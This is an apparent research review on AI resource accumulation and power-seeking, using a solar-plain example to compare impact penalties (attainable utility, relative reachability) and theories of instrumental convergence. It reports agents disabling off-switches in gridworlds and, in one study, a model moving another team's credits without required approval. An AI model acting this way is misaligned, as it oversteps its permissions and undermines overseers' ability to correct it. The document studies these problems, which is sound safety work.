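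Ownership of the AI systems also matters. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new legal form for companies run by AI, the "A-corp", which could hold property and make contracts in its own name. The law would require every A-corp to have identifiable human owners. If a handful of people owned all the shares, they might hold decisive power. If ownership were spread among millions of people, much of the new wealth would belong to them, although they might still have little control over how the AI managers used it.

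Diminishing returns offer stronger protection in the example. The company would build on the sunniest parts of the plain first, so later sites would yield less. Suppose the AI system's growth rate starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year, to 45%, then 40.5%, while everyone else continues to grow at 3%. Its share peaks at about 23% after 27 years and then declines. Returns may not diminish that quickly, because a system that reinvests in research can find better ways to use poor sites. But a few years of very fast growth don't necessarily lead to dominance.

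### When would a superintelligence trade instead of stealing?

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic about how a very powerful AI system would treat people. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, so the superintelligence must buy or steal it. Thompson begins with a world in which governments can punish theft, then removes people's protections one at a time.

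If punishing a theft costs people less than suffering it, their threat to punish is credible and the superintelligence buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so a sufficiently patient superintelligence takes only part of what they have. If people can't leave, it may still do better by "taxing" them, because people who lose everything have no reason to go on producing. Thompson's condition for this is:

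δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Here δ is the superintelligence's discount factor, which works like γ in reinforcement learning. S is what it gains in the first year by stealing everything, s is what it can steal in each later year, and T is what it gains each year by taxing. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the superintelligence prefers taxing when δ is at least two thirds.

In the worst case, the superintelligence has only one opportunity to take anything. People can respond by producing only enough to live on unless it pays them in advance, since it can't steal zinc that hasn't been produced. Thompson concludes that theft is unrestrained only if punishment, escape and patience all fail at once.

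All these protections depend on people owning or producing what the superintelligence wants. The solar plain has no owner who could punish a theft, move away or stop working. A patient system leaves people some zinc so that they will make more, but has no such reason to leave part of the plain empty, because just as much sun will shine on it next year either way. A boundary constraint rules out theft, which leaves the system to choose between buying and claiming. Claiming is the better deal whenever collecting an unclaimed resource costs less than buying an owned one.

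Thompson gives a reason why even a far more capable AI system might still need people. Its computing power may have better uses than routine work, so it could gain by leaving that work to humans. This is the economic principle of comparative advantage. The principle guarantees that both sides gain from trade, but not that people earn enough to pay for land and energy after AI systems have bid up the prices.

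Near the end, Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal, but its activities might harm people as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay it to cause less harm, and that the greater the harm, the stronger their incentive to find a way to pay. However strong that incentive, people with 10% of the world's resources may have little to offer a self-sufficient system that holds the other 90%.

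### Would AI systems seek such gains?

The best-known argument that AI systems would accumulate resources is an informal one, which Stephen Omohundro made in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. Resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would all have a reason to gather them. Turner's later paper on power, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which he wrote with several colleagues, offers a leading mathematical version of this idea. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the paper's argument before criticizing it. Turner and his colleagues define an agent's power in a situation s as:

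Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the agent's attainable utility in s, measured as total discounted reward, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and his colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, situations with more options give an agent at least as much power. Suppose that claiming the plain would let the company end up permanently with a power station, a data centre or a factory, while leaving it alone allows only one lasting outcome. If we assign four different rewards to these four outcomes in every possible order, the best outcome requires the plain in three quarters of the orderings, and a sufficiently far-sighted agent would claim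 it in those cases. From results like this, Turner and his colleagues conjectured that very far-sighted agents will usually pursue power by gathering resources, leaving other agents worse off.

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the theorem falls well short of the conjecture because it mostly supports a claim about shutdown, which leaves an agent with only one option. He also describes an imaginary "Dreamland", a network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that the states are much alike, then counting options is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the rewards it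 has, so its behaviour under shuffled rewards reveals little about what it will do.

Thorstad also points out that agents do not pursue every useful thing regardless of their other values. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This example is less persuasive for unclaimed resources, because claiming an empty plain may not seem to conflict with those values. A better reason for doubt is that wanting more of something is different from wanting all of it. For example, Thorstad hopes to receive his monthly salary, but like most people he does not want to rule the world.

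The goal of the power company's system is known, so it hardly matters what most reward functions favour. If the goal is to generate as much electricity as possible, every unit of the plain is useful. If the goal is to keep one town's lights on, the system needs only enough capacity for the town and perhaps a reserve. Much therefore depends on whether designers give AI systems goals with an upper limit.

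In Thompson's model, patience protects people, because a patient superintelligence preserves their future output. In Turner's conjecture, patient agents are the ones that accumulate power. Both could be right, in which case a patient AI system would be more careful to preserve what people produce and more inclined to claim everything else.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much. He represents an agent's situation as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about. If one choice allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. If a choice expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take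 it. A free claim on the plain comes close to this, since the company could always leave the land unused.

Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so it may be impossible to say which choice gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes prefers the veto, because it guarantees a good result and the boost gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with random goals will do in all such cases.

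He expects the usefulness of power to predict behavior better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which serves almost any goal. In a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power carries risks and other downsides, it may be a poor guide to what agents will do. This suggests that the incentive to accumulate could strengthen as a system's share grows. A system with 1% of the world's resources might have good reasons to stop expanding, while one that sees a safe path to 90% has fewer.

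Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. In his example, each person in a very deferential group can choose the pizza toppings, because the others will always agree. Land is different because the town cannot build where the company has already built.

AI systems could accumulate resources even if they are not especially drawn to doing so. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents need money, energy and above all computing power, whatever their goals are. They expect A-corps that squander these resources to lose to competitors and eventually run out of them. They welcome this, because A-corps with something to lose respond to fines. But the same process would favour A-corps that claim open resources early.

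### Tests of current AI agents

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether existing AI agents take forbidden shortcuts to complete their work. They gave ten language models command-line tools and seven realistic computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to keep a team's cloud services running when the budget has almost run out. The official procedure is to scale services down or request an extension. The shortcut is to move credits from another team without the finance department's required approval.

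The researchers created eight versions of each task and ran each version three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the files, accounts and settings each agent left behind to determine whether it had taken the shortcut. After the researchers corrected two results by hand, the total was 86 runs with a shortcut, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. The rate also varied considerably with the conditions.

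| Condition | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |

Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. When the official procedure for the cloud budget was blocked, the model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and said the finance department could reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

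The versions that permit the shortcut come closest to lawful gain. Agents took a useful shortcut about four times as often when the rules allowed it, and they almost never took a useless one, so both permission and usefulness seem to matter. But being allowed to move another team's credits is different from being able to claim something no one owns. The tasks also end once the agent has done its job, so they don't test whether it would accumulate more than it needs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their tasks are short and involve no lasting institutions or interaction between agents.

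An agent could therefore avoid every forbidden shortcut in these tests and still claim the entire plain. Researchers could test for this directly by having an agent run a business for a long time with access to resources that no one owns, giving it a goal that requires only some of them, and recording how much it leaves for others.

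## How does an attainable-utility penalty treat the same gains?

A boundary constraint scores a claim on one unit of the plain the same as a claim on all 90. An attainable-utility penalty applies to such claims because more solar capacity makes the company's AI system better at any goal that needs electricity. But the size of the penalty can depend more on what would have happened if the system had waited than on how much the system gains.

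Resources affect attainable utility because they can give an agent new options. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states as an inequality that if an agent gets new options and keeps all its old ones at no extra cost, the best result it can expect cannot get worse, though it may stay the same. For example, a robot that guards a door gains nothing from an extra 90 units of solar capacity. Real acquisitions also take time and may provoke other people, and the calculation has to include those effects.

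### The formula

Designers who use the penalty first choose some auxiliary goals. These are reward functions that the agent does not pursue, and they serve only to measure how its abilities change. The formula that Turner and colleagues proposed uses the following terms:

- R(s, a) is the reward for the assigned task when the agent takes action a in situation s.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
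- Qᵢ(s, a) is the Q-value of action a for auxiliary goal i, calculated as if the agent pursued that goal from the next step on.
- λ is the multiplier that sets the strength of the penalty.

The agent then maximizes an adjusted reward:

Penalty(s, a) = sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = sum over all i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and an agent that does nothing could collect 50 on each. An action that raises one figure to 60 and lowers the other to 40 has a penalty of 20. The formula adds the absolute sizes of the changes, so a gain can't cancel a loss. The penalty is then divided by the scale, which is 100, and multiplied by λ, so the action reduces the agent's reward by 0.2λ. The division matters because the numbers in a reward function are arbitrary. If the designers doubled every auxiliary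 reward, the penalty and the scale would both double, and the reduction would stay the same.

The auxiliary goals can also be arbitrary. Turner and colleagues drew 30 at random by default, although five were enough in their small simulated worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single random goal in much larger worlds.

Turner and colleagues describe λ loosely as the designers' view of how far the assigned reward might be wrong. Its size matters only relative to that reward, so designers who multiply R by ten must also multiply λ by ten to get the same behaviour. In their small worlds, reaching the exit gave a reward of 1 and ended the run, after which the agent could achieve none of the auxiliary goals. The penalty for leaving therefore equalled the scale, so the net reward for exiting was 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never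 left.

The penalty also depends on the baseline against which the agent's actions are compared. One candidate is the world as it was when the agent started, but then the agent would be penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and would have a reason to prevent them. Another is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Under that baseline, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt saves the vase, collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be destroyed, because an intact vase keeps the world different from the one without the robot. Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step only, so the agent is penalised for a change once, when it makes it, and is never penalised for doing nothing.

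The paper's chosen baseline would penalize the company more or less once, when it takes land on the plain. The never-acted baseline would penalize it at every step for holding land it would not otherwise have had, and the company could end the penalty by giving the land back. This incentive to undo an earlier action looks perverse in the vase example, but it might be welcome here.

### Why gains cost as much as losses

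Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind when they penalized agents for becoming more capable. The penalty seems odd otherwise, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at doing what people really want. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers will switch it off unless it hides in the factory. An agent that is off can achieve nothing, so hiding leaves it with far more attainable utility than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding. The designers need to remain able to correct the agent, in addition to needing it to remain able to do the right thing.

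The main rival measure, relative reachability, counts only losses. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed it at DeepMind to fix a weakness in an older measure, which asked only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. An agent that had broken one vase could not get back, so breaking 99 more cost it nothing extra. Relative reachability asks how many states of the world the agent can still reach, and how easily:

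Relative reachability penalty = average over all states x of max[Reach(baseline, x) − Reach(current, x), 0]

Reach(s, x) ranges from 0, if the agent can never get from s to x, to 1, if it is already there. Without discounting, it is the highest achievable probability of eventually reaching x. The maximum discards every case in which the agent can reach a state more easily than before.

If the company can give the plain back whenever it likes, claiming it makes no state unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty is zero even though the company now holds ten times as much capacity. If the construction were permanent, the penalty would be positive because the agent could never again reach a state in which the plain was empty. The extra 90 units of capacity would still add nothing to the penalty.

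Krakovna and colleagues showed that the two penalties share one general form, which Naiff and Goel (2023) also set out in their review, *Low-impact agency*. Both penalties take a set of values at the baseline, subtract the values at the current state, apply a function to each difference and add up the results. Relative reachability uses one value per state and counts only losses. Attainable utility preservation uses one value per auxiliary goal and counts the absolute change. Designers can swap these parts, so advocates of reachability could choose to penalize gains in reachability too, rather than ignore resource gains.

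An attainable-utility penalty applies to these gains too if it counts increases as well as decreases. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains can interfere with desirable changes more than penalizing losses does. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this research, notes that taking the vase off the conveyor belt increases both reachability and attainable utility. A penalty on both increases and decreases therefore penalizes the robot for the rescue it was built to perform.

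### Scoring the claim

The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any published experiment. The reward at each step equals the capacity the company holds, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The only auxiliary goal uses the same reward. A claim takes one step, during which the company still has its original 10 units. Claiming is the only way to gain capacity, and "doing nothing" means running the existing panels as before.

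Holding 100 units forever is worth 100 / (1 − 0.99), or 10,000. If the system claims the plain now, it earns 10 in this step and has 10,000 waiting for it in the next:

Q(claim) = 10 + 0.99 × 10,000 = 9,910

If it does nothing, it earns 10 and can still claim the plain one step later:

Q(nothing) = 10 + 0.99 × 9,910 = 9,820.9

The difference is 89.1, or about 0.9% of the value of doing nothing, so the penalty for a tenfold gain in resources is only 0.009λ. The formula assumes that an agent that idles now will pursue the auxiliary goal as well as possible from the next step on, which here means claiming the plain. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of claiming it one step later. The delay matters even less for a more far-sighted system. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used by default, the change is under 0.4%.

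Now suppose a rival will take the plain for good unless the company claims it at this step. If the company does nothing, it will have 10 units forever, which is worth 1,000.

| Situation | Value of claiming now | Value of doing nothing now | Change | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else wants the plain | 9,910 | 9,820.9 | 0.9% | 0.009λ |
| A rival is about to take it for good | 9,910 | 1,000 | 891% | 8.91λ |

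The company ends up with the same 100 units in both rows, but the penalty is almost a thousand times as large in the second. Claiming the plain is worth 8,910 more to the system than never claiming it. Designers would need a λ above 1,000 to make the claim unprofitable if the plain is contested, and above about 982,000 if it isn't.

This pattern has some merit, because a contested claim takes land from someone who was about to use it, while a claim on land nobody wants may deprive no one for the moment. But the comparison includes only rivals who are ready to act. If the town would have taken twenty years to grow onto the plain, it does not count as a rival today, and slow neighbours are the ones a fast-growing AI system could most easily leave with nothing.

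Turner and colleagues had noticed the underlying problem in the case of shutdown. In their example, the agent will be switched off unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent is on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1 / (1 − γ), and waiting one step before disabling it is worth γ / (1 − γ). The difference is 1 for any value of γ. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch is worth 250, but the penalty counts a gain of only 1.

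The designers' remedy was to look further ahead. They compare the agent's abilities after it acts and then idles for several steps with its abilities after it idles for the whole period. In the shutdown example, the agent that only idles is off by then, so the gap is large. Looking further ahead would also help on the plain if a rival were due in five steps. A one-step comparison would end before the rival arrived, whereas a nine-step comparison would compare a value of 10,000 with one of 1,000.

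Looking further ahead helps only if waiting eventually removes the opportunity. On the uncontested plain, the system can still claim the land after nine idle steps or nine hundred, so the gap remains about 90 on a base of about 9,910.

Both results depend on the choice of auxiliary goals. If the set contains only goals like guarding a door, the plain would add little to the penalty, contested or not, because solar capacity doesn't help achieve them. Designers who want to discourage accumulating energy can include goals that need it, but then they are relying on their own list of what matters.

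### Charging the agent for serving its own goal

In 2020 Turner proposed a version of the penalty that needs no auxiliary goals. It rests on his catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is that if an agent's goal differs from what people want, the best plan for achieving it tends to cause a catastrophe because gaining power helps the agent achieve the goal. He defines an objective catastrophe as an event that destroys many agents' ability to get what they want, such as an asteroid strike.

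Two claims support the conjecture. The first is that people who keep control of the future can still achieve much of what they value, since they can rebuild after most setbacks if they have energy, time and skill. The second is that an agent realistically takes control away from people only to use it for its own goal. Turner allows for exceptions, such as an agent that values harm for its own sake, or an AI system that triggers a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. Outside such cases, an agent with no incentive to gain power would have no incentive to cause a catastrophe, and designers could remove the incentive to gain power without describing human values.

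The argument is informal, and Thorstad's doubts about whether most goals favour power apply to it too. But it covers unclaimed resources. In one of Turner's illustrations, someone seizes and fortifies another person's settlement, and the previous owner can then do very little with the land. If someone occupies an unclaimed plain next to a town, the town also loses the use of land it might have needed, even though nobody has stolen anything from it.

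To turn the conjecture into a formula, Turner started from the original penalty with a single auxiliary goal, survival, which pays 1 for every step that the agent is switched on:

Charge = λ × |Q_survival(s, a) − Q_survival(s, ∅)| / Q_survival(s, ∅)

Survival is a fairly good stand-in for power, because most ways of gaining power also make an agent harder to switch off. Turner then made four changes.

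**He replaced survival with the agent's own goal.** A very capable agent might find a way to become much better at its real task while its measured ability to survive stayed the same. For instance, it could build a machine that watches its behaviour and restrains it whenever it starts to pursue survival. Such a trick can't work if the penalty measures the real task, because the agent can't become better at a goal without becoming better at that goal. The charge becomes:

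λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

Here Q refers to the assigned reward R. This is a narrower idea of power than the usual one. Tarsney argues that a measure meant to predict what agents with unknown goals will do should not depend on those goals. But the designers of a particular system know which goal they assigned.

**He left out the immediate reward.** A Q-value includes whatever the agent earns at the current step, so the formula above would charge it for simply doing its job. Turner wanted to charge only for increases in what the agent could achieve afterwards. He therefore compared V, the agent's attainable utility, in the situations that follow:

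λ × |E[V after a] − E[V after ∅]| / Q(s, ∅)

E is the expected value, used because the outcome may be uncertain. Turner noted, crediting the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, that this penalty is safe only if it is safe for the agent to pursue reward one step at a time, because one-off gains are no longer penalized. If the company drained the town's batteries and sold the electricity within a single step, with no lasting effect on its own prospects, it would receive no penalty.

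**He changed the denominator.** Q(s, ∅) grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the same increase costs a powerful agent less. Turner thought the charge should do the reverse. An agent might get from 50% to 90% of the best possible result by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 90% to 99% would probably involve taking power away from people. He divided instead by what the agent loses if it idles for one step:

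λ × |E[V after a] − E[V after ∅]| / [V(s) − Q(s, ∅)]

The division also handles opportunities that stay open. If the agent loses very little by waiting one step, the numerator and denominator are both small, so the penalty doesn't vanish. When doing nothing is already the best choice, the denominator is zero, and under Turner's rule the agent does nothing.

**He stopped charging for losses.** With auxiliary goals, a loss could be a sign that the agent was damaging something people cared about. When the goal is the agent's own, it already has a reason to avoid losses. Many cautious plans also involve settling for less than the best possible result, and Turner did not want to discourage them. The final formula is:

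Charge = λ × max(E[V after a] − E[V after ∅], 0) / [V(s) − Q(s, ∅)]

The agent's true objective is now its reward minus this penalty, and one worry is that it could become powerful at pursuing that objective without triggering the penalty. Turner replied that adjusted reward can never exceed plain reward, since the adjustment only subtracts, so limiting the agent's ability to earn plain reward also limits its ability to earn adjusted reward. He acknowledged that the agent's ability to earn adjusted reward can still rise within that limit.

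### The own-goal version on the plain

With the same assumptions as before, the new formula gives the same charge whether or not a rival is waiting.

| | Nobody else wants the plain | A rival is about to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility after claiming | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Attainable utility after doing nothing | 9,910 | 1,000 |
| Increase due to the claim | 90 | 9,000 |
| Loss from idling for one step | 89.1 | 8,910 |
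| Charge | 1.01λ | 1.01λ |

The values match because, when the best action gives the same immediate reward as doing nothing, the loss from idling is exactly γ times the increase in attainable utility. Dividing the increase by the loss therefore always gives 1/γ, which is 1.01 when γ is 0.99. The original penalty for the uncontested claim was small, and the new one is more than a hundred times as large.

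However, the same algebra applies to a gain of any size. Suppose the plain has room for only one more unit. Holding 11 units forever is worth 1,100, and doing nothing leaves the system with 1,099, because it can claim the unit a step later. The increase is 1, the loss from idling is 0.99, and the charge is again 1.01λ. The charge would also be 1.01λ if the only available improvement were replacing some old panels with better ones that added a unit of capacity.

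A flat penalty can deter small claims but allow large ones, because the benefit of a claim grows with its size. Suppose λ is 1,000, so that the penalty is about 1,010 for claiming either a single unit or the whole plain. The unit is worth 99 to the system and the plain is worth 8,910, so the system would leave the unit alone and take the plain.

Turner's method for choosing λ assumes that the penalty differs between such plans, but the two claims in the example receive the same penalty. He wanted to start with a large λ and lower it slowly until the agent did something useful. For this to be safe, the penalty for catastrophic plans must be considerably larger than the penalty for the most far-reaching plan the designers would welcome, perhaps ten times as large.

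The result is better when the system faces several options at once. If it can claim any amount of the plain in one step, the penalty is about half of 1.01λ for taking half and only 0.011λ for taking one unit. The formula then penalizes the fraction of the best available gain that the agent takes. This gives the system a reason to take less when a much larger gain is available, but the formula doesn't distinguish between cases where the largest available gain is one solar panel and cases where it is a whole plain.

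The total penalty also depends on the number of steps. If the system can claim only one unit at a time, each claim is the best action available, and the system is penalized 1.01λ for each of the 90 claims. Plans for gaining power in the real world would probably take many steps, so their total penalty might be far larger than the single-step claim suggests. But a long and harmless project would also accumulate penalties, and a system that found a way to take everything in one move would be penalized only once. Splitting the claim also increases the total under the original penalty, because idling for one step then delays every remaining claim. On the uncontested plain, that penalty is about 0.0086λ for the first of the 90 one-unit claims, almost as much as for taking the whole plain in one step, and about 0.37λ for all 90 together.

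### Stealing and wrecking

Neither version of the penalty depends on who owns the resources. To compare theft with claiming, suppose that the plain doesn't exist and the only possible gain is the town's 10 units, which will still be there next step. Taking them is worth 1,990 and waiting is worth 1,980.1, so the original penalty for taking them is 0.005λ. The own-goal penalty is 1.01λ. All these numbers would be the same if the 10 units were empty land.

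Now suppose the system wrecks the panels. If it could never have used them, then with the plain still open it could hold just as much capacity after wrecking them as after doing nothing, so both versions of the penalty are zero. If it could have taken them, wrecking them lowers its attainable utility from 1,980.1 to 1,000, and the original penalty is 0.495λ, about 99 times the penalty for stealing them. The own-goal version is still zero because it ignores losses.

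The table below compares the three rules when the town's boundary includes its panels and each gain is the only one available.

| What the system does | Boundary constraint | Original penalty | Own-goal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the plain, which nobody else wants | No violation | 0.009λ | 1.01λ |
| Claims the plain before a rival does | No violation | 8.91λ | 1.01λ |
| Claims a single unit that nobody else wants | No violation | 0.0009λ | 1.01λ |
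| Takes the town's panels | Violation | 0.005λ | 1.01λ |
| Wrecks panels it could have taken | Violation | 0.495λ | 0 |
| Wrecks panels it could never have used | Violation | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the original penalty's column depend on the choice of a single auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues normally used random goals that could attach a reward to any state of the world, and some of these goals would favour states in which the town's panels are intact. Wrecking the panels would then reduce the agent's ability to achieve those goals, and the agent would be penalised. A designer could also add the goal of keeping the town's lights on. The own-goal version lacks this protection because it has no auxiliary goals.

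Turner would probably answer that the last two rows describe acts the system has no motive for. Wrecking the panels brings it no capacity, and his conjecture concerns harm an agent does to gain something. If the system were rewarded for electricity sold instead of capacity held, it would have a motive, because a town without panels has to buy its power. But wrecking the panels would then raise the system's attainable utility, so the own-goal version would penalize it. That version would still not penalize damage the system causes by accident or as a side effect of its work.

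Naiff and Goel call penalties of this kind "indexical" because they track only the agent's own abilities. The town's prospects affect the penalty only where they overlap with the agent's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead measures people's power directly. For each person, it estimates how well they could attain each of their possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines the results into a single figure. Adding a goal the person cannot attain leaves the figure unchanged, while improving their ability to attain any existing goal raises it.

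Under such a measure, wrecking the panels would count as a harm whether or not the company could have used them, because the residents would be less able to light their homes. Claiming the plain would also count as a harm if any of the residents' possible goals involved building there. But the AI system would need a model of what people could do and which goals they might have, a requirement Turner had wanted to avoid.

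## Has the penalty been shown to restrain resource gain?

The calculations for the solar plain show what the penalty formulas imply, but not how an agent behaves when it learns or plans under them. Published experiments have used crates, vases, off-switches and patterns of living cells. None appears to have let an agent accumulate resources over a long period, so the evidence about resource gain is indirect.

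### Five small worlds

The earliest published tests used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built or borrowed five of them. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and a run lasted at most 20 steps. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in four of the worlds and for rescuing a vase in the fifth. Each world also let the agent do something undesirable, for which the researchers subtracted 2 from a score the agent never saw.

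| World | What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Penalty on losses only | Full penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correction | Disabling its off-switch | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the conveyor belt | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
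| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The agent with the full penalty had a perfect model of its world, planned nine steps ahead, and compared each action with idling for all nine steps. A simpler learning agent, which compared each action with one idle step, failed Correction unless λ was above 1. With λ that high, it wouldn't finish any level that ends at a goal square, so it had no reason to disable the switch.

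The comparison with relative reachability mostly reflects design choices. Krakovna and colleagues had found that relative reachability passes the Offset world if it doesn't discount the future. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five worlds if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

The agents in the last two columns differed only in whether the penalty counted gains, and they behaved differently only in Correction. The experimental case for penalizing gains therefore comes from one world, in which the gain was staying switched on. The switch-off came within two steps, well within the nine steps that the agent's comparison covered, so Correction resembles a plain that a rival is about to take. The five worlds include nothing like a plain that nobody else wants.

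Treating Correction as evidence about land or energy assumes that an agent that accepts shutdown would also refrain from hoarding resources. Thorstad points out that Turner's later work on power made the same move, from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources, "without extended argument".

### SafeLife

The next tests used SafeLife, a game that adds a player to Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) explains that the game's designers focused on negative side effects and left other safety problems to future versions.

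In 2020 Turner and colleagues trained agents on four SafeLife tasks. Three rewarded the agent for creating grey cells in marked areas, and the fourth for removing red cells. The levels contained fragile green patterns that did not affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the agent had left them alone.

The gridworlds had dozens of possible states, but SafeLife has billions, so learning Q-values for goals that attach a random reward to every state was impractical. The researchers trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent first spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal. It then learned its real task under the penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

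| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The exact figures vary between runs. In a separate set on the easy task, the same settings gave just over half the side effects and 98% of the reward. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting position protected the green cells better in two of the tasks, but the agent usually earned no reward under it when new cells kept appearing at random.

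These results are good evidence that the penalty can reduce accidental damage in a complicated world. They provide almost no evidence about accumulation, because the safety score counted only green cells. An agent could have filled the rest of the grid with its own cells and still received a perfect score. The agents would also have had little reason to invest in distant gains, because with the discount factor γ at 0.97, a reward 100 steps away kept only about 5% of its weight.

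### The off-switch check

Turner ran a much smaller test of the own-goal version in 2020, on the Correction level. Under the original penalty, the learning agent disabled its off-switch and completed the level whenever the multiplier λ was 1 or less. Under the own-goal version, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. Designers could therefore set λ as low as just above 0.125 and still be able to switch the agent off.

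This result is limited evidence about power. Turner explained that the penalty came from following the best route to the goal. The penalty for the best action is about λ per step, so a threshold of one eighth would fit a route with eight such steps and a reward of 1 at the end. An agent on an equally long route with no off-switch would incur the same penalty. The agent may have accepted shutdown because the penalty left it nothing to gain from completing the task.

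Victoria Krakovna, first author on the relative reachability paper, objected that nobody had validated the own-goal version experimentally. Turner called this incorrect, but thought it fair to say that nobody had done so thoroughly. Krakovna answered that the off-switch check was far from sufficient. She later proposed a world in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. With a good penalty, some value of λ should make the agent deliver the strawberry without taking over the world, whereas with a bad one, raising λ would move the agent straight from taking over the world to doing nothing. Correction, the off-switch check, can't distinguish the two penalties, because the agent can reach its goal there only by disabling the switch.

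The same design would work for the solar plain. A system assigned to keep the town's lights on could use the existing panels alone, claim all 90 free units as well, or do nothing. No published experiment with either version of the penalty seems to have offered an agent a choice like this. None seems to have included resources that help an agent gather more, or slow-growing neighbours who lose room as the agent expands. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints the gridworld and SafeLife experiments, and Turner acknowledges in it that it offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

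### Does the penalty measure power?

Even a well-designed experiment could mislead if the penalty relies on a poor auxiliary goal, because the goal is only a stand-in for power and could miss a large gain. The choice of goal mattered a good deal in SafeLife. When Turner and colleagues replaced the compressed view with a random weighting of a coarser image, the penalty removed 48% of the side effects in the task with random new cells, but it made no difference in the task of removing red cells. Adding more goals didn't reliably help either. Four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, which surprised the researchers.

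Turner addressed the problem of poor stand-ins with the own-goal version, which doesn't need stand-ins. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that this version protects people. People need to remain able to achieve their own goals, but the penalty limits the AI system's ability to achieve a different goal. Limiting the system's ability protects people's ability only if both depend on how much general power the system has. Shah didn't believe that the penalty would keep this power low unless it was so strong that the system did nothing.

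Even a penalty based on a perfect measure of power would cause problems, because information is a source of power. Tarsney shows that gaining information can only expand the set of prospects open to an agent. The penalty would therefore apply when the company's system surveyed the plain, even if the system never claimed any of it.

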